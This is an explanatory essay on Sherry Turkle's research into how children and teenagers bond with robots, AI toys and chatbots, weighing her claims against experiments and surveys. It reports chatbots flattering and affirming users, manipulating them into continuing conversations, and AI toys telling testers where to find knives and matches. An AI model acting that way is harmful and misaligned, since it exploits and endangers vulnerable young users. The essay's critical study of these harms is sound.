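# Sherry Turkle on children, teenagers and AI companions

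## What Turkle found when children met computers and robots

Sherry Turkle is an American sociologist and licensed clinical psychologist who has studied people's relationships with computers since the late 1970s. She is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and, according to her faculty page, the founding director of its Initiative on Technology and Self. She uses "artificial intimacy", the title of her September 2026 book, to mean relationships with machines that perform closeness and care. She argues that young people become attached to chatbots and talking toys that cannot return the attachment, and that this harms their capacity for empathy, solitude and conversation. "Pretend empathy" is her term for a machine's display of understanding and concern with no feeling or commitment behind it. In *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, she writes that a machine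 "has no stake in the conversation" when someone tells it their troubles.

These claims rest on more than four decades of fieldwork. Turkle is an ethnographer who goes where people use a machine, watches them and asks them about it. Cole (2026), in *How AI Chatbots Are 'Deskilling' Human Empathy*, credits her early books with documenting life in chatrooms and online games without judging it. Turkle became a critic later. In *The Empathy Gap*, she recalls having been "something of an enthusiast" in the early 1980s, when she saw online life as a place where people could express sides of themselves they usually repressed.

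### Toys that seemed to think

*The Second Self* (1984) drew on Turkle's work with children who owned the first electronic toys, including the handheld games Merlin and Simon and the talking Speak and Spell. In the 1920s, the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had studied how children decide what is alive and concluded that they go by movement. A wind-up toy stops counting as alive once a child realises it does not move by itself, and older children narrow the test further, to breathing and metabolism.

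Piaget's test was little help to children deciding whether a plastic box that played tic-tac-toe but didn't move was alive. *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (Turkle, 2007) describes a shift from physics to psychology, as children began asking whether the object could think on its own. They settled on "sort of alive". They also separated consciousness from life, so that a computer might be aware of them without being alive.

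The toys also changed what children said about people. Children used to compare people with pets, which they assumed had feelings, and concluded that people are special because they can reason. Turkle says in ASME's *The Robotic Moment* that once a toy could reason, children decided that people are special because they feel. One child told her that computers would do a lot of the jobs but that people would still "have families and love each other".

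Turkle thought at the time that later generations might learn how computers worked and see through their apparent intelligence. She concedes in her 2007 paper that this did not happen. Within a few years, both children and adults had learned to ignore how computers worked and respond to their behaviour.

### Toys that needed looking after

The Tamagotchi, a toy fad of 1997, was a virtual creature on a tiny screen in a plastic egg. Its owner had to feed, clean and amuse it, and rows of hearts showed how full and happy it was. A neglected one died, or in the American version became an angel and went back to its home planet. Parents looked after the eggs during school hours. Furby, a furry talking toy, followed in 1998, and Sony's robot dog AIBO and Hasbro's doll My Real Baby came soon after. Turkle calls these toys "relational artifacts," machines that behave as if they have feelings and care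 about their user.

A simple, fixed program was enough to convince most children between five and nine that they were teaching a Furby English. A new Furby spoke only "Furbish" and gradually switched to simple English phrases. Turkle, Breazeal and colleagues point out in *Encounters with Kismet and Cog* that it would do this whatever language the child spoke to it.

In one study, 30 elementary school children took Furbies home. Most grew attached to them, and when the toys began to break, most of the children turned down a replacement and wanted their own Furby "cured". Ron, six, reasoned that something so smart should have arms, because "it might want to pick up something or to hug me". Katherine, five, was confident that hers loved her back. The criterion for life had shifted a second time, to how the children felt about a toy and how they thought it felt about them.

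Turkle describes a shift from projection, in which a child imagines an object's inner life, to engagement, in which the child responds to an inner life the object presents as its own. Her 2006 diary in the London Review of Books compares digital dolls with teddy bears. A teddy bear does nothing, so the child has to supply its wishes and moods, while a digital doll that cries inconsolably or calls out "Hug me!" comes with its wishes already decided. Turkle uses two girls to illustrate the two kinds of play. Deborah, 13, said in the early 1980s that using a computer meant putting "a piece of your mind into the computer's mind". Twenty years later Fara, 11, said a robot was like "something you love, kind of like another person, like a baby".

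The same toys led Turkle to a maxim she still repeats. People nurture what they love, but they also come to love what they nurture, she told Laine Perfas (2026) in *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?* The children's refusal of replacements is weaker evidence for engagement than it looks, because children have always rejected substitutes for a worn-out bear, and the Furby study didn't include a bear for comparison. Their talk of a cure, and of a toy that loved them back, is closer to the evidence she needs.

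*Alone Together* (2011), which brings the robot studies together, adds the phrase "alive enough". Children who used it no longer asked whether a thing was alive, but whether it was alive enough for some purpose. Turkle's favourite illustration comes from a Darwin exhibition in New York in 2005, where her daughter, then 14, looked at a motionless Galapagos turtle and said the museum could have used a robot. A 12-year-old visitor agreed that live turtles were unnecessary for what they did there. Her father was upset, because the whole point was that they were real. Turkle takes the children's answers as indifference to life, but her daughter also thought it was a shame to bring the turtle so far and put it in a cage, which sounds as much like sympathy for the animal.

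### Kismet and Cog

The fullest record of Turkle's method comes from a study in the summer of 2001, when she and the roboticists Cynthia Breazeal and Brian Scassellati introduced 60 children to two robots at MIT. Olivia Dasté joined them for the analysis. Kismet was a head on a platform, with doll's eyes, paper ears and red rubber lips. It made faces, seemed to meet a person's gaze, babbled, and could sometimes repeat a word. Cog was a metal upper body that turned towards people and copied their arm movements. The paper on the study gives the children's ages as 8 to 13, but it describes several who were five, six or seven, and Turkle's later account gives the range as 5 to 13.

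Families volunteered after seeing invitations at summer programmes and community organisations. Each child had about 20 minutes of individual time with a robot, then an interview with a clinical researcher, then about half an hour with the robot in a group. Most children met only one of the two robots. The researchers filmed the sessions and interfered as little as they could.

Both robots were unfinished research machines and kept failing. Kismet's microphone broke down, and one of Cog's arms did not work all summer. Children seldom thought a robot's silence was a fault, even when an adult had just told them it was. They said Kismet was deaf, ill, shy, too young to understand, or asleep with its eyes open. Chi, six, was sure Kismet was speaking Korean, a language he did not know. Mort, five, decided that Cog, which had no voice, was talking in sign language. Some children coaxed and stroked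 the robots. Others got angry, and two boys pushed objects into Kismet's mouth, but they did not walk away either.

Many of the excuses let children keep believing that the robot cared, and when they could no longer believe it, they took it personally. Jonathan, eight, whose older brothers beat him up, concluded that Kismet had stopped talking to him because it liked his brothers better. Eugene, also eight, asked it over and over to say "I love you" and looked close to tears when it stayed silent. When it babbled again a few minutes later, he announced with relief that it had said the words.

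Scassellati did not want children to leave thinking that Cog was alive, so he showed 30 of them the computers behind it and the monitors that displayed what its cameras picked up, and he let them drive it. Turkle and colleagues report that this had very little visible effect. Blair, nine, had said before the demonstration that Cog was alive because it moved on its own. After steering it herself, she said that it felt more alive, "maybe because this time I got to move it". The paper likens the demonstration to telling a child that a best friend's mind consists of electrical impulses, which is true but doesn't change the friendship. This comparison explains why the lesson failed, but it also implies that a child can understand a mechanism and keep a relationship without being confused about either. Turkle replies that the friend, unlike Cog, does care.

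A minority of the children were more skeptical. Steven, 13, thought a robot could be a friend "but not a good friend", because it had no heart, and Philip, 12, agreed that it might have a broken eye but not a heartbreak. Scassellati's demonstration confirmed the view of the few children who had approached the robots as mechanisms from the start.

### The upside-down test and Hello Barbie

In 1999, Freedom Baird, a graduate student who had adopted two gerbils and a Furby, came up with a test that Turkle discusses in *Alone Together*. A person holds a Barbie doll, a Furby and a gerbil upside down in turn, and the test measures how long it takes before their feelings make them turn each one back. The Barbie does not react, the gerbil squirms in real distress, and the Furby whines and says it is scared. In Turkle's account, even people who are certain that the Furby has no mind find this hard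 to bear.

Radiolab's *Furbidden Knowledge* (2011) repeated the exercise in a studio with a few children, using a hamster instead of a gerbil. It described the exercise as a kind of emotional Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by whether it can pass for a person. The experiment is very loose, since someone may turn a Furby upright out of pity or because the noise is annoying, and timing them doesn't show which. But it does capture a reaction that an interview would probably miss, because most adults would say that a Furby feels nothing if asked.

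By 2015 Turkle had moved from describing such toys to opposing one, Hello Barbie, which Mattel was about to release. The doll used AI to ask children questions and remember their answers. When a researcher asked about it at a scientific conference on children and screens, Turkle called it "a pretend empathy device" and said such toys were "toxic environments for children", Splinter reported. In a Big Think talk that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, she paraphrased what the doll tells children. Barbie says she kind of hates her own sister and is jealous of the child's, then asks whether the child hates her sister too. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Assault on Empathy*, Turkle argues that children can learn chess from a machine because it really does play chess, but cannot learn empathy from a machine that has none.

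That claim is about effects on children over years, and nobody had followed children with such a doll for that long. Each speaker at the 2015 conference first admitted how little anyone knew and then described their worries.

### How far the method reaches

Turkle's interviews and observations are good evidence of what children say and do in front of a machine, but they cannot show how the machine affects them later. Turkle and colleagues call the Kismet and Cog work exploratory and "not experimental", and according to Grantome, the grant behind it paid for the study of "first contact". Some of the talk of friendship was prompted by the interviewers' standard questions, which included whether the robot was alive and whether it could be a friend, but nobody prompted the hugs and kisses.

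Her publications also make the cases hard to count. The 2007 paper attributes the remark about a Furby needing arms to six-year-old Ron, while the Kismet paper attributes it to a boy named Charlie, also six. Disguised names may well explain the difference, but a reader cannot tell whether one child made the remark or two did. Numbers have to come from other people's experiments.

*What do children make of robot dogs?* (Jarrett, 2009) summarises a study by Gail Melson and colleagues, who filmed 72 children aged 7 to 15 during 45 minutes with an AIBO robot dog and 45 minutes with a live Australian Shepherd. The children rated the live dog as more real and more alive, and they prodded AIBO and picked it up as they would an object. Yet more than 80 percent of them talked to the robot and gave it commands as often as they did with the dog, and nearly half petted it gently at least once. They were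 also no more likely to say that hitting the robot was all right than hitting the dog.

Peter Kahn, a University of Washington psychologist who co-authored that experiment, later led a larger one with a humanoid robot. *Robovie, You’ll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) tested 90 children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15. Each child spent 15 minutes with Robovie, which greeted them by name, showed them an aquarium, asked for a hug and played a guessing game. A hidden operator controlled the robot throughout. An experimenter then interrupted the game and led Robovie to a closet while it protested that this was unfair and that it was scared of the dark. A 50-minute interview followed.

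| Share of children who said that | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% | 60% |
| Robovie can be their friend | 83% | 87% | 60% | 77% |
| they might go to Robovie for comfort if sad | 53% | 60% | 52% | 55% |
| putting Robovie in the closet was not all right | 57% | 70% | 37% | 54% |

For comparison, 98 percent objected to putting a person in the closet and nobody objected to putting a broom there. Most children were happy for someone to own or sell Robovie, and 14 percent said a person could not own it. When the interviewer suggested that a person at a computer had been running the robot, 81 percent disagreed.

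Both experiments support Turkle's description of children's behaviour, and their controls were far better than hers. Her phrase "sort of alive" also fits the Robovie study, where 38 percent of the children would not call the robot either living or not living. Two smaller comparisons support the contrast between projection and engagement. Kahn's group watched 80 preschoolers with an AIBO and a stuffed dog. The children more often brought the stuffed dog to life in play, and also mistreated it more, while they more often tried to get AIBO to respond. For her dissertation, which Kahn and colleagues describe, Rachel Severson asked children aged 7 and 10 whether they had to pretend that a toy could feel. They said they had to pretend with a stuffed dog but not with a robot dinosaur.

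The Robovie figures need to be read with some care, because an operator supplied social skills that no robot of the time had, so the children were responding partly to a person. The children objected readily in the interview, but coders recorded a spoken response from no more than 4 percent of them while the experimenter was leading the robot away. Few children of any age, however, would contradict an adult in a laboratory. The drop at 15 doesn't settle whether this kind of attachment fades with age, because Kahn's team had no adult group for comparison.

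Neither these two experiments nor Turkle's measured lasting effects. A Zurich pilot, *Comparison of Children's Behavior toward Sony's Robotic Dog AIBO*, went beyond a first meeting, with eleven weekly visits from a live dog and then eleven from AIBO. It recorded how near the 14 children stayed to the dogs, how much they stroked them and how often they laughed, but not how they later treated other people.

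Turkle and Kahn agree on how children behave with robots but disagree about what the behaviour means, so counting hugs cannot settle the dispute. Kahn's team expects children to form "substantial and meaningful relationships" with robots and suggests, as Melson's did, that such machines may belong to a new category, neither living thing nor artifact. Turkle's 2007 paper answered an earlier article by Kahn and others that listed authenticity among the standards for judging how people and robots interact. She objected that such standards measure only what people attribute to a robot. In her view, a relationship also depends on what the robot feels, and it feels nothing.

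They agree about more than the hugs. In the University of Washington's *Can mechanical pets teach kids life lessons* (2002), Kahn said of AIBO that "he doesn't really care about you, even if it seems like he does", and in The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?* he warned that replacing animals and people with robots would impoverish children. His team also worries about how to design Robovie's successors. A robot that obeys every order may teach a child to act like a master, and it removes the quarrels through which children learn fairness from one another. A robot built to push back, as Robovie was, has to claim feelings and rights it does not have. Kahn and colleagues call both designs problematic and say they have no easy answer.

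## How chatbots and AI toys win young people's attachment

Turkle's account of this attachment begins long before chatbots, with toys such as the Furby. She told Laine Perfas that these toys showed how readily people bond with an object that seems to respond to them. Social media then got people used to turning to a screen when they felt sad or bored. Generative AI, which composes a new reply to whatever a user says, combined the two in a machine people can confide in at any hour.

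Turkle calls social media the "gateway drug" to artificial intimacy. In her 2025 *Preface to the 10th Anniversary edition of Reclaiming Conversation*, she bases this claim on fieldwork in homes, workplaces and schools, where she found that people most wanted to avoid the stress of talking face to face. In the 2010s they avoided it by texting, and a chatbot lowers the risk further. She hears "I'd rather text than talk" more than any other remark, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Lifting a few with my chatbot* (2024). Her interviewees also tell her that other people disappoint, judge and abandon them.

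This history describes a culture more than any one child. An eight-year-old in 2026 was born about twenty years after the first Furby and may well talk to a chatbot before opening a social media account. The drug metaphor also goes further than the fieldwork can support. Interviews can show why people like texting, but to show that social media leads to AI companions, someone would have to follow the same teenagers for years and see whether the heaviest social media users were more likely to take up AI companions.

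### What generative AI adds to the robots

The machines in Turkle's early studies followed simple scripts or kept breaking down, so the children had to make excuses for them. Children rarely have to do this for a chatbot, because it answers what they have said, and it does so without the hidden operator that Robovie needed.

Chatbots also affirm their users. Cooperman (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy*, a review of Turkle's book, quotes her description of the "golden rule" that chatbots follow, which is to neutralise a negative feeling, soothe an anxious one and affirm the user. After Babel's *Artificial Intimacy* traces this behaviour partly to training. Developers have people rate a model's replies and then adjust the model towards the replies they liked, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People tend to like comfort and validation, so the model learns to supply them,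 and unlike a friend it never gets tired.

A Psychiatric Times (2026) commentary warns that better memory will deepen users' emotional dependence, because a system that recalls a user's history and preferences will seem to "get" them without explanation. The commentary reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, now considers better memory a more important advance than better reasoning.

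Turkle's maxim that people love what they nurture explains children's attachment to toys such as the Tamagotchi better than their attachment to chatbots. A chatbot doesn't need feeding, and Turkle now says it appeals because it will always be available and require nothing in return. The child receives care from the machine instead of giving it. This may make the attraction stronger or weaker, but the earlier studies can't show which because they were mostly of children giving care.

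Turkle does not think that knowing a companion is only a machine protects anyone from becoming attached to it, and she offers herself as evidence. *How Computers Reprogrammed Our Inner Lives* (So, 2026) describes how her research associate gave ChatGPT Turkle's memoir and told it to play Turkle's mother, who died in 1968. The replies were sentimental and full of clichés, and Turkle knew that nobody was speaking to her. She still couldn't take her eyes off the screen, and she asked it why her mother had left her father. Scassellati's demonstration of the robot Cog had made just as little difference to most of the children.

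The companies have reasons to encourage this attachment. Turkle argues in the preface that Silicon Valley makes money by keeping people at their screens, and in her 2024 talk she described simulated empathy as a way to keep users happily engaged. Gleick, in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, notes that companion apps charge monthly fees and that Character.AI, one of the largest, has advertised "AIs that feel alive". A company that charges a flat fee earns more if its product is hard to give up, though its income does not rise with every extra hour of talk, as advertising income can. The children's advocacy group Fairplay, in *AI Toys are NOT Safe for Kids*, cites a Harvard Business School study which found that popular chatbots often manipulate users into continuing a conversation.

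### The chatbot's "I"

"Whenever a program says 'I,' it's a deception," Turkle writes in a passage that Gleick quotes, and she calls this the original sin of artificial intimacy. She told Hayes (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*, that people are wired to hear a first-person voice as human. When a chatbot tells a user "I hear you", or worse, that "we" are going to work on a problem together, the user starts to feel that somebody is there. In her view nobody is there, so nobody cares what the user does once the conversation ends. The sin is "original" because the rest depends on it, since an offer of sympathy or love means little unless there is someone to make it.

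Some people dispute the premise that chatbots aren't conscious. Gleick describes how the biologist Richard Dawkins spent hours talking to Anthropic's chatbot Claude and told it that it was conscious. Gleick considers this a delusion and compares it with reactions to ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. One version imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's words into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary knew how it worked and still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

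It is hard to attribute people's attachment to chatbots entirely to the word "I". ELIZA sometimes referred to itself, but most of its lines were about the user, and the Tamagotchi won children's devotion without any conversation. The Common Reader's *The Simple Change Tech Bros Refuse to Make* quotes a short history in which systems from the 1960s to the 1990s often avoided "I", and designers accepted it by the time of Siri and Alexa because it made interaction smoother. The same piece prints ChatGPT's defence of the word as a grammatical convenience, in which "I don't know" means only that the system cannot answer reliably.

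That defence is about how a user should interpret the word "I", but Turkle's complaint is about how people react before they interpret anything. Her own evening with "Harriet" suggests that she is right about the reaction. It also suggests that "deception" is not quite the right word, since she held no false belief that a correction could have removed. If so, a label saying "this is an AI" would do little to change the reaction, and removing the "I" might do somewhat more. But a chatbot that called itself "this system" could still remember a teenager's troubles and praise everything they wrote. An experiment comparing it with one that says "I" would show how much the pronoun matters.

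### The boy in Chicago

Cooperman describes an example from Turkle's book of a child confused by a chatbot. An eight-year-old boy in Chicago uses the same phone to talk to his grandparents in China and to ChatGPT, so he sees them as the same kind of thing, personalities he can reach by phone.

The example works because the boy's inference is sensible. If his grandmother lived nearby, she would hug him, cook for him and get cross with him, and no one could mistake a chatbot for her. Because she lives far away, he knows her only as a voice that asks about his day, and a chatbot can do that too. In Turkle's history, people talked through machines before they talked to them, and this boy has done the same without any social media.

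Cooperman then lists what the boy is spared, including tight hugs, pipe smoke and the need for patience. This list may be her own elaboration, so the boy himself may have said less than the passage suggests. Children can also group things by one shared feature without thinking they are alike in other ways. Most children in the Robovie study accepted that the robot could be a friend, and most also accepted that someone could own it. To find out whether the boy has confused the two, an interviewer would have to ask him who would be sad if he stopped calling, or who misses him. If he named the chatbot as readily as his grandmother, the case would be as serious as Turkle believes.

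### Sewell Setzer and the argument about guardrails

The teenage case Turkle has written about most directly is that of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who became attached to a Character.AI chatbot and died by suicide. In *A 14-Year-Old Boy Killed Himself to Get Closer to a Chatbot*, she and Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, write that his death prompted calls for guardrails, such as age requirements, parental sign-offs and better handling of phrases that point to self-harm. They call these "worthy conversations" but say they distract from a more important truth, that artificial intimacy is no substitute for human connection.

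Their argument depends on when a guardrail acts. A filter that catches talk of self-harm acts after the attachment has formed and doesn't change it. That is a fair criticism of relying on filters alone, but it doesn't make discussing them a distraction. A filter that sends a teenager in danger to a person who can help is worth having, whatever one thinks of the friendship.

A single death can show that such an attachment is possible and can be intense, but not how often this happens or what would have happened to the same boy without the chatbot, because suicide seldom has one cause. The article's headline presents his motive as a fact, though no one else can know it. Newspapers also cover these cases because they ended terribly, so even a long list of them is weak evidence about ordinary users. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from Virginia's legislative commission on technology, notes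 that the New York Times documented more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbots within a year. The report still finds little evidence that design features cause emotional harm across the population, though it finds a growing body of correlations.

### How many teenagers use AI companions

The publicity for *Artificial Intimacy*, on MIT STS's *Artificial Intimacy* page and Turkle's website, states that over 70 percent of teenagers and nearly a third of American adults "rely on AI for companionship and emotional support", and that many prefer it to human relationships. The figure for teenagers closely matches a spring 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and technology. Scientific American's *How Are AI Chatbots Affecting Teen Development?* reports the survey's main results, and JCOTS gives those of the other surveys.

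| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | US teenagers | having ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | US teenagers | using one regularly | over half |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | teenagers who had used one | spending as much time with it as with friends, or more | 19% |
| Pew, 2025 | US teenagers | using any chatbot | 64% |
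| Pew, 2025 | US teenagers | using one almost daily | 28% |
| Pew, 2026 | US adults | using one for companionship or emotional support | 14% |

The 72 percent had used a companion at least once, which is much less than relying on one. Regular use, at over half, is closer to reliance, but the survey counted a few times a month as regular. None of these figures measures a preference for machines over people. The 19 percent, or about 14 percent of all teenagers, comes nearest, but a teenager may spend a lot of time with a chatbot because friends are busy. The publicity's claim about adults is about twice Pew's figure. A British survey by the AI Security Institute did find that around a third of respondents had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year, but this too measures use rather than reliance.

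The two surveys of teenagers also seem inconsistent, since more teenagers told Common Sense Media that they had used a "companion" than told Pew that they used chatbots at all. Part of the gap arises because Common Sense Media asked whether they had ever used one, while Pew asked about current use. The definition may also contribute, since Common Sense Media asked about chatbots designed for personal or emotionally supportive conversation, and some teenagers may have counted a general chatbot that they once asked for advice. Hachette's *Artificial Intimacy*, publicity for another edition of the book, reports that eight in ten members of Generation Z say they could form a deep emotional attachment to a machine. They were predicting their own behavior, so the figure doesn't measure how many have formed such an attachment.

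On the cautious reading, about one teenager in seven spends as much time with AI companions as with friends. If that is right, what Turkle describes is common enough to matter, and she doesn't need the larger claim.

### What Turkle asks for

Turkle wants children to have no AI friends. The Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn’t actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023) reported that she advised "a hard line" against AI that promises to be a good friend. In November 2025 she joined about 80 experts and 80 organisations in signing Fairplay's advisory against buying AI toys. She said in Fairplay's *AI Toys Unsafe for Kids this Holiday Season, Advisory Warns* (2025) that "there is only harm when a child has an AI 'friend'" and that nothing would make chatbot products safe for children, because the threat is "existential".

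The advisory gives five reasons:

- Most AI toys run on the same models as the chatbots that have already harmed older children. Testers from the consumer group U.S. PIRG found toys that told them where to find knives or talked about sex.
- Young children trust readily and cannot yet tell a real friend from a manufactured one. In one study that Fairplay cites, 75 percent of children aged 3 to 10 believed that Amazon's Alexa always tells the truth.
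- The toys smooth over conflict and so may weaken children's relationships and resilience.
- They record what children confide, and some also use cameras and facial recognition. Companies can use the data to sell things to the family.
- They take time from play in which the child does the imagining.

Manufacturers could fix some of these problems with better filters and stricter rules on data. The Independent's *Parents group is warning about dangers of AI toys* describes how the Miko 3 robot responded to an inappropriate question by suggesting that a grown-up could explain it better. The same robot told testers where to find matches when they had set the user's age to five, so the fix was far from complete. Even better safeguards would not prevent misplaced trust, the danger Turkle has in mind, because a child would find it easier to believe in a toy that never said anything alarming.

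The evidence for that danger is weaker than Turkle's wording suggests. Fairplay admits that nobody yet knows what happens when a child who is first learning to form relationships deeply trusts an AI toy, and it infers the harm from research on child development. Its claim that these toys "may" or "could" do harm is easier to defend than Turkle's claim that they "only harm". A parent can reasonably decline to buy an untested toy because it might do harm, without believing that every such toy injures every child.

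On January 7, 2026, Turkle also signed a letter that Fairplay and U.S. PIRG sent to the heads of Mattel, Miko, Curio Interactive, FoloToy, Keyi Robot and Little Learners Toys. According to Fairplay's *100+ Experts and Organizations Urge Transparency from AI Toy Companies* (2026), the signers asked the companies to publish their answers to two senators who had inquired about safeguards. They also asked for more openness about which models the toys use, how the companies test them and what happens to children's data. These requests are much smaller than the advisory's. Disclosure would give parents and regulators something to check, but it cannot reassure Turkle if no guardrail can make a toy safe.

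Turkle also wants chatbots to stop saying "I". She rejects the common defence that young people can use chatbots to practise for difficult conversations with others. In a Wired interview that MIT News' *Maybe Chatbots Shouldn’t Get to Say ‘I’ or ‘Me’* excerpts, she said that once people are bathing in "the warm soup of total acceptance", talking to the chatbot becomes the goal.

Part of the case for safer design comes from Turkle's co-author Pataranutaporn. In Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*, he said he did not want people to conclude that chatbots are simply good or bad, because their effects depend on their design and how people use them. In KQED's *Our Chatbot Friends and Lovers*, he singles out chatbots that never push back as dangerous, which implies that chatbots that do would be less dangerous. The psychologist who wrote the Scientific American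 article, a member of an American Psychological Association panel on AI and adolescents, wants companies to design for young people from the start by limiting features that prolong use, reminding teenagers what a chatbot cannot do, and making problems easy to report.

Researchers could test much of this by giving teenagers different designs and tracking their friendships and moods. But no result would answer the part of Turkle's objection that chatbots don't care about teenagers, which would apply even to a chatbot that disagreed with a teenager and told them to go and see their friends.

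### Age limits and laws

Lawmakers have mostly favored safer design. JCOTS counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 American states in 2026, and 16 states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July. Ten of the bills that passed had specific provisions for minors. The laws focus on dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking, and they generally regulate the product without forbidding people to befriend chatbots. Virginia's legislature sent its two bills for further study, and JCOTS recommended bringing them back with rules on design features and transparency.

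Character.AI went further than most of these laws when it announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. That comes close to what Turkle wants, though only at one company and for teenagers who do not lie about their age. But JCOTS argues that policy cannot usefully separate AI companions from general chatbots used for company, because the same technology and design features produce the risks in both. A ban on companions alone would not have affected the boy in Chicago, who was talking to ChatGPT.

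## Solitude, play and the making of an inner life

Turkle objects even to well-behaved chatbots because of a theory about how children grow up. She trained in psychoanalysis and came to MIT to finish a book about it, as she recalls in The Tech's *Wired in a conversation* (2024). Psychoanalysts hold that children take in the people who care for them, a process called internalisation. A child whose father has calmed them many times, for example, learns to calm down in the same way when the father is not there. In the psychoanalytic view, this is how a child develops an inner life.

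Turkle applied the theory to chatbots in a Boston Globe newsletter of October 16, 2026, excerpted in MIT News' *Getting too close to an AI chatbot?* She said that children build an inner life by bringing the people around them inside, but that with a chatbot "there is nothing to bring inside" because no caring person is there. She suspects that the people who build chatbots don't see the problem. In her 2025 preface, she recalls the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson telling her in the late 1970s that engineers are "not convinced that people have an interior" because they don't need one for their purposes.

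### Learning to be alone

Donald Winnicott, a British paediatrician and psychoanalyst, gave a lecture in 1957 called "The Capacity to be Alone" and later included it in *The maturational processes and the facilitating environment* (1965). He meant being content without anyone else's attention, rather than being physically isolated. A prisoner in solitary confinement may be unable to be alone in this sense. Winnicott argued that small children learn to be alone while their mother is present, which he admitted was a paradox.

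In Winnicott's account, a small child cannot yet hold itself together without help from a reliable adult. When the adult is there and wants nothing from the child, it can stop reacting to things and drift without aim until it feels an impulse that seems its own. Over time the child internalizes the reliable adult and needs her in the room less and less. Winnicott wrote that the unhealthy alternative is "a false life built on reactions to external stimuli".

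In an interview for Longreads, Turkle told Gross (2015) about walking to Macy's in Brooklyn with her grandmother as a girl. They were mostly silent, each with her own thoughts, and Turkle knew that someone was protecting her while she learned to think. She contrasts this with a baby bouncer that has a slot for an iPad, which keeps pulling the child's attention outwards.

*Reclaiming Conversation* (2015), as quoted on Goodreads, defines solitude as being "contentedly and constructively alone" and traces it to successful human connection in early childhood. Turkle had warned in Edge's *What Should We Be Worried About?* (2013) that children who aren't taught to be alone "only know how to be lonely", and she repeated the line when *Reclaiming Conversation* came out. She argues that people who cannot bear their own company go to others to be told who they are. She told Gross that they use other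 people as "spare parts" and so never form the friendships that would make them less lonely.

Gross objected that a parent in the 1950s could be just as absent without any device. Turkle basically agreed, but replied that technology gives such neglect "a sort of social permission" by making it look progressive. She concedes a good deal here, because if the harm comes from a missing adult, a chatbot that a child uses for ten minutes in a house full of attentive people is much less dangerous than one that replaces them.

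Turkle complains that chatbots require nothing in return, which makes them similar in one way to the mother in Winnicott's theory, who makes no demands. But the mother can also keep the child company without speaking. A chatbot is company only while it is answering, so a child who wants its company has to keep talking and reacting. Turkle noticed something similar when she tried chatbots during the pandemic. She writes in the preface that solitude let her hear her own voice, while the chatbots led her to "the pretend desires of beings that did not exist".

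"Nothing to bring inside" is still too strong. Winnicott allowed that a cot or a pram could represent the mother for a while, though only because she was reliably there. A teenager who confides in a chatbot for years will probably take in something too, perhaps its phrases, or the expectation that a good listener always agrees. The book's claim, quoted by Cooperman, that chatbots "provide mirrors rather than relationships" is more plausible. A teenager can take in a flattering picture of themselves, which may be more harmful than taking in nothing.

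Winnicott based his theory on watching mothers with infants and on psychoanalytic sessions, in which he came to see a patient's silence as an achievement. His lecture does not compare groups of children, and nobody can observe a child internalizing a parent. The theory gives Turkle a reason to expect harm, but other researchers would have to test whether it occurs.

### Adults left with their thoughts

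How well adults tolerate being alone with their thoughts is easier to test. Timothy Wilson, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, and his colleagues published 11 studies with more than 700 participants in *Science* in 2014. In the basic procedure, as Simply Psychology's *Just think* describes it, participants put away their phones and writing materials, then sat alone in a room for 6 to 15 minutes and entertained themselves with their thoughts. In one study, they first felt and rated an electric shock. They then spent 15 minutes alone with a button that would deliver it again, and many pressed it.

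The shocks made headlines, but Fox and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, point out that 57 percent of participants never shocked themselves and only 17 percent did so more than twice. Nearly everyone therefore spent nearly all of the time just thinking. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014), in *Would you fund this movie?*, reply that they had expected people to enjoy thinking and were surprised that participants did not, even when given time to prepare and choose their topics. A later study, *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, treats the shocks as the strongest clue that thinking can be unpleasant, because a preference for music or a phone might only mean that people like those more than thinking.

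Even on Wilson's reading, the shock study does not show that technology caused the discomfort. Every participant gave up their phone, so the study did not compare heavy users with light ones, and it had no earlier generation for comparison. Wilson's own explanation does not involve phones. He said in Medical Xpress (2014) that the mind is "designed to engage with the world" and that most people without training in something like meditation prefer an outside activity. In a write-up of the study, the British Psychological Society raised two possibilities that both fit the data. Constant stimulation may have made people unfamiliar with their own minds, or people may have built so many distractions because they were uncomfortable with their minds.

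The people who took the shocks were also students, most of whom would have been small children in the 1990s, long before tablets, so using tablets in infancy can't explain their restlessness. Wilson's remark about training gives Turkle some support, since she too thinks that people have to learn solitude, but he was talking about adults who meditate and she is talking about early childhood.

### A doll and a Ropet

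When a girl decides that her doll is sad because nobody invited it to a party, she has to imagine the sadness, the reason for it and whatever cheers the doll up, probably by drawing on something she has felt herself. This kind of projection exercises a child's imagination and lets her look at her own feelings from a safe distance.

The AI pet Ropet requires much less of a child than a puppy or a doll does. Cooperman describes how a child can say something nice to this furry toy and get instant, cheerful affection, whereas she would have to win over a frightened puppy slowly. The puppy would have taught her patience, and the doll would have made her invent the story. A toy like Ropet creates the scenario for her, and she learns to ask the questions it can answer and make the choices it allows. Turkle writes that "the space for self-reflection closes down."

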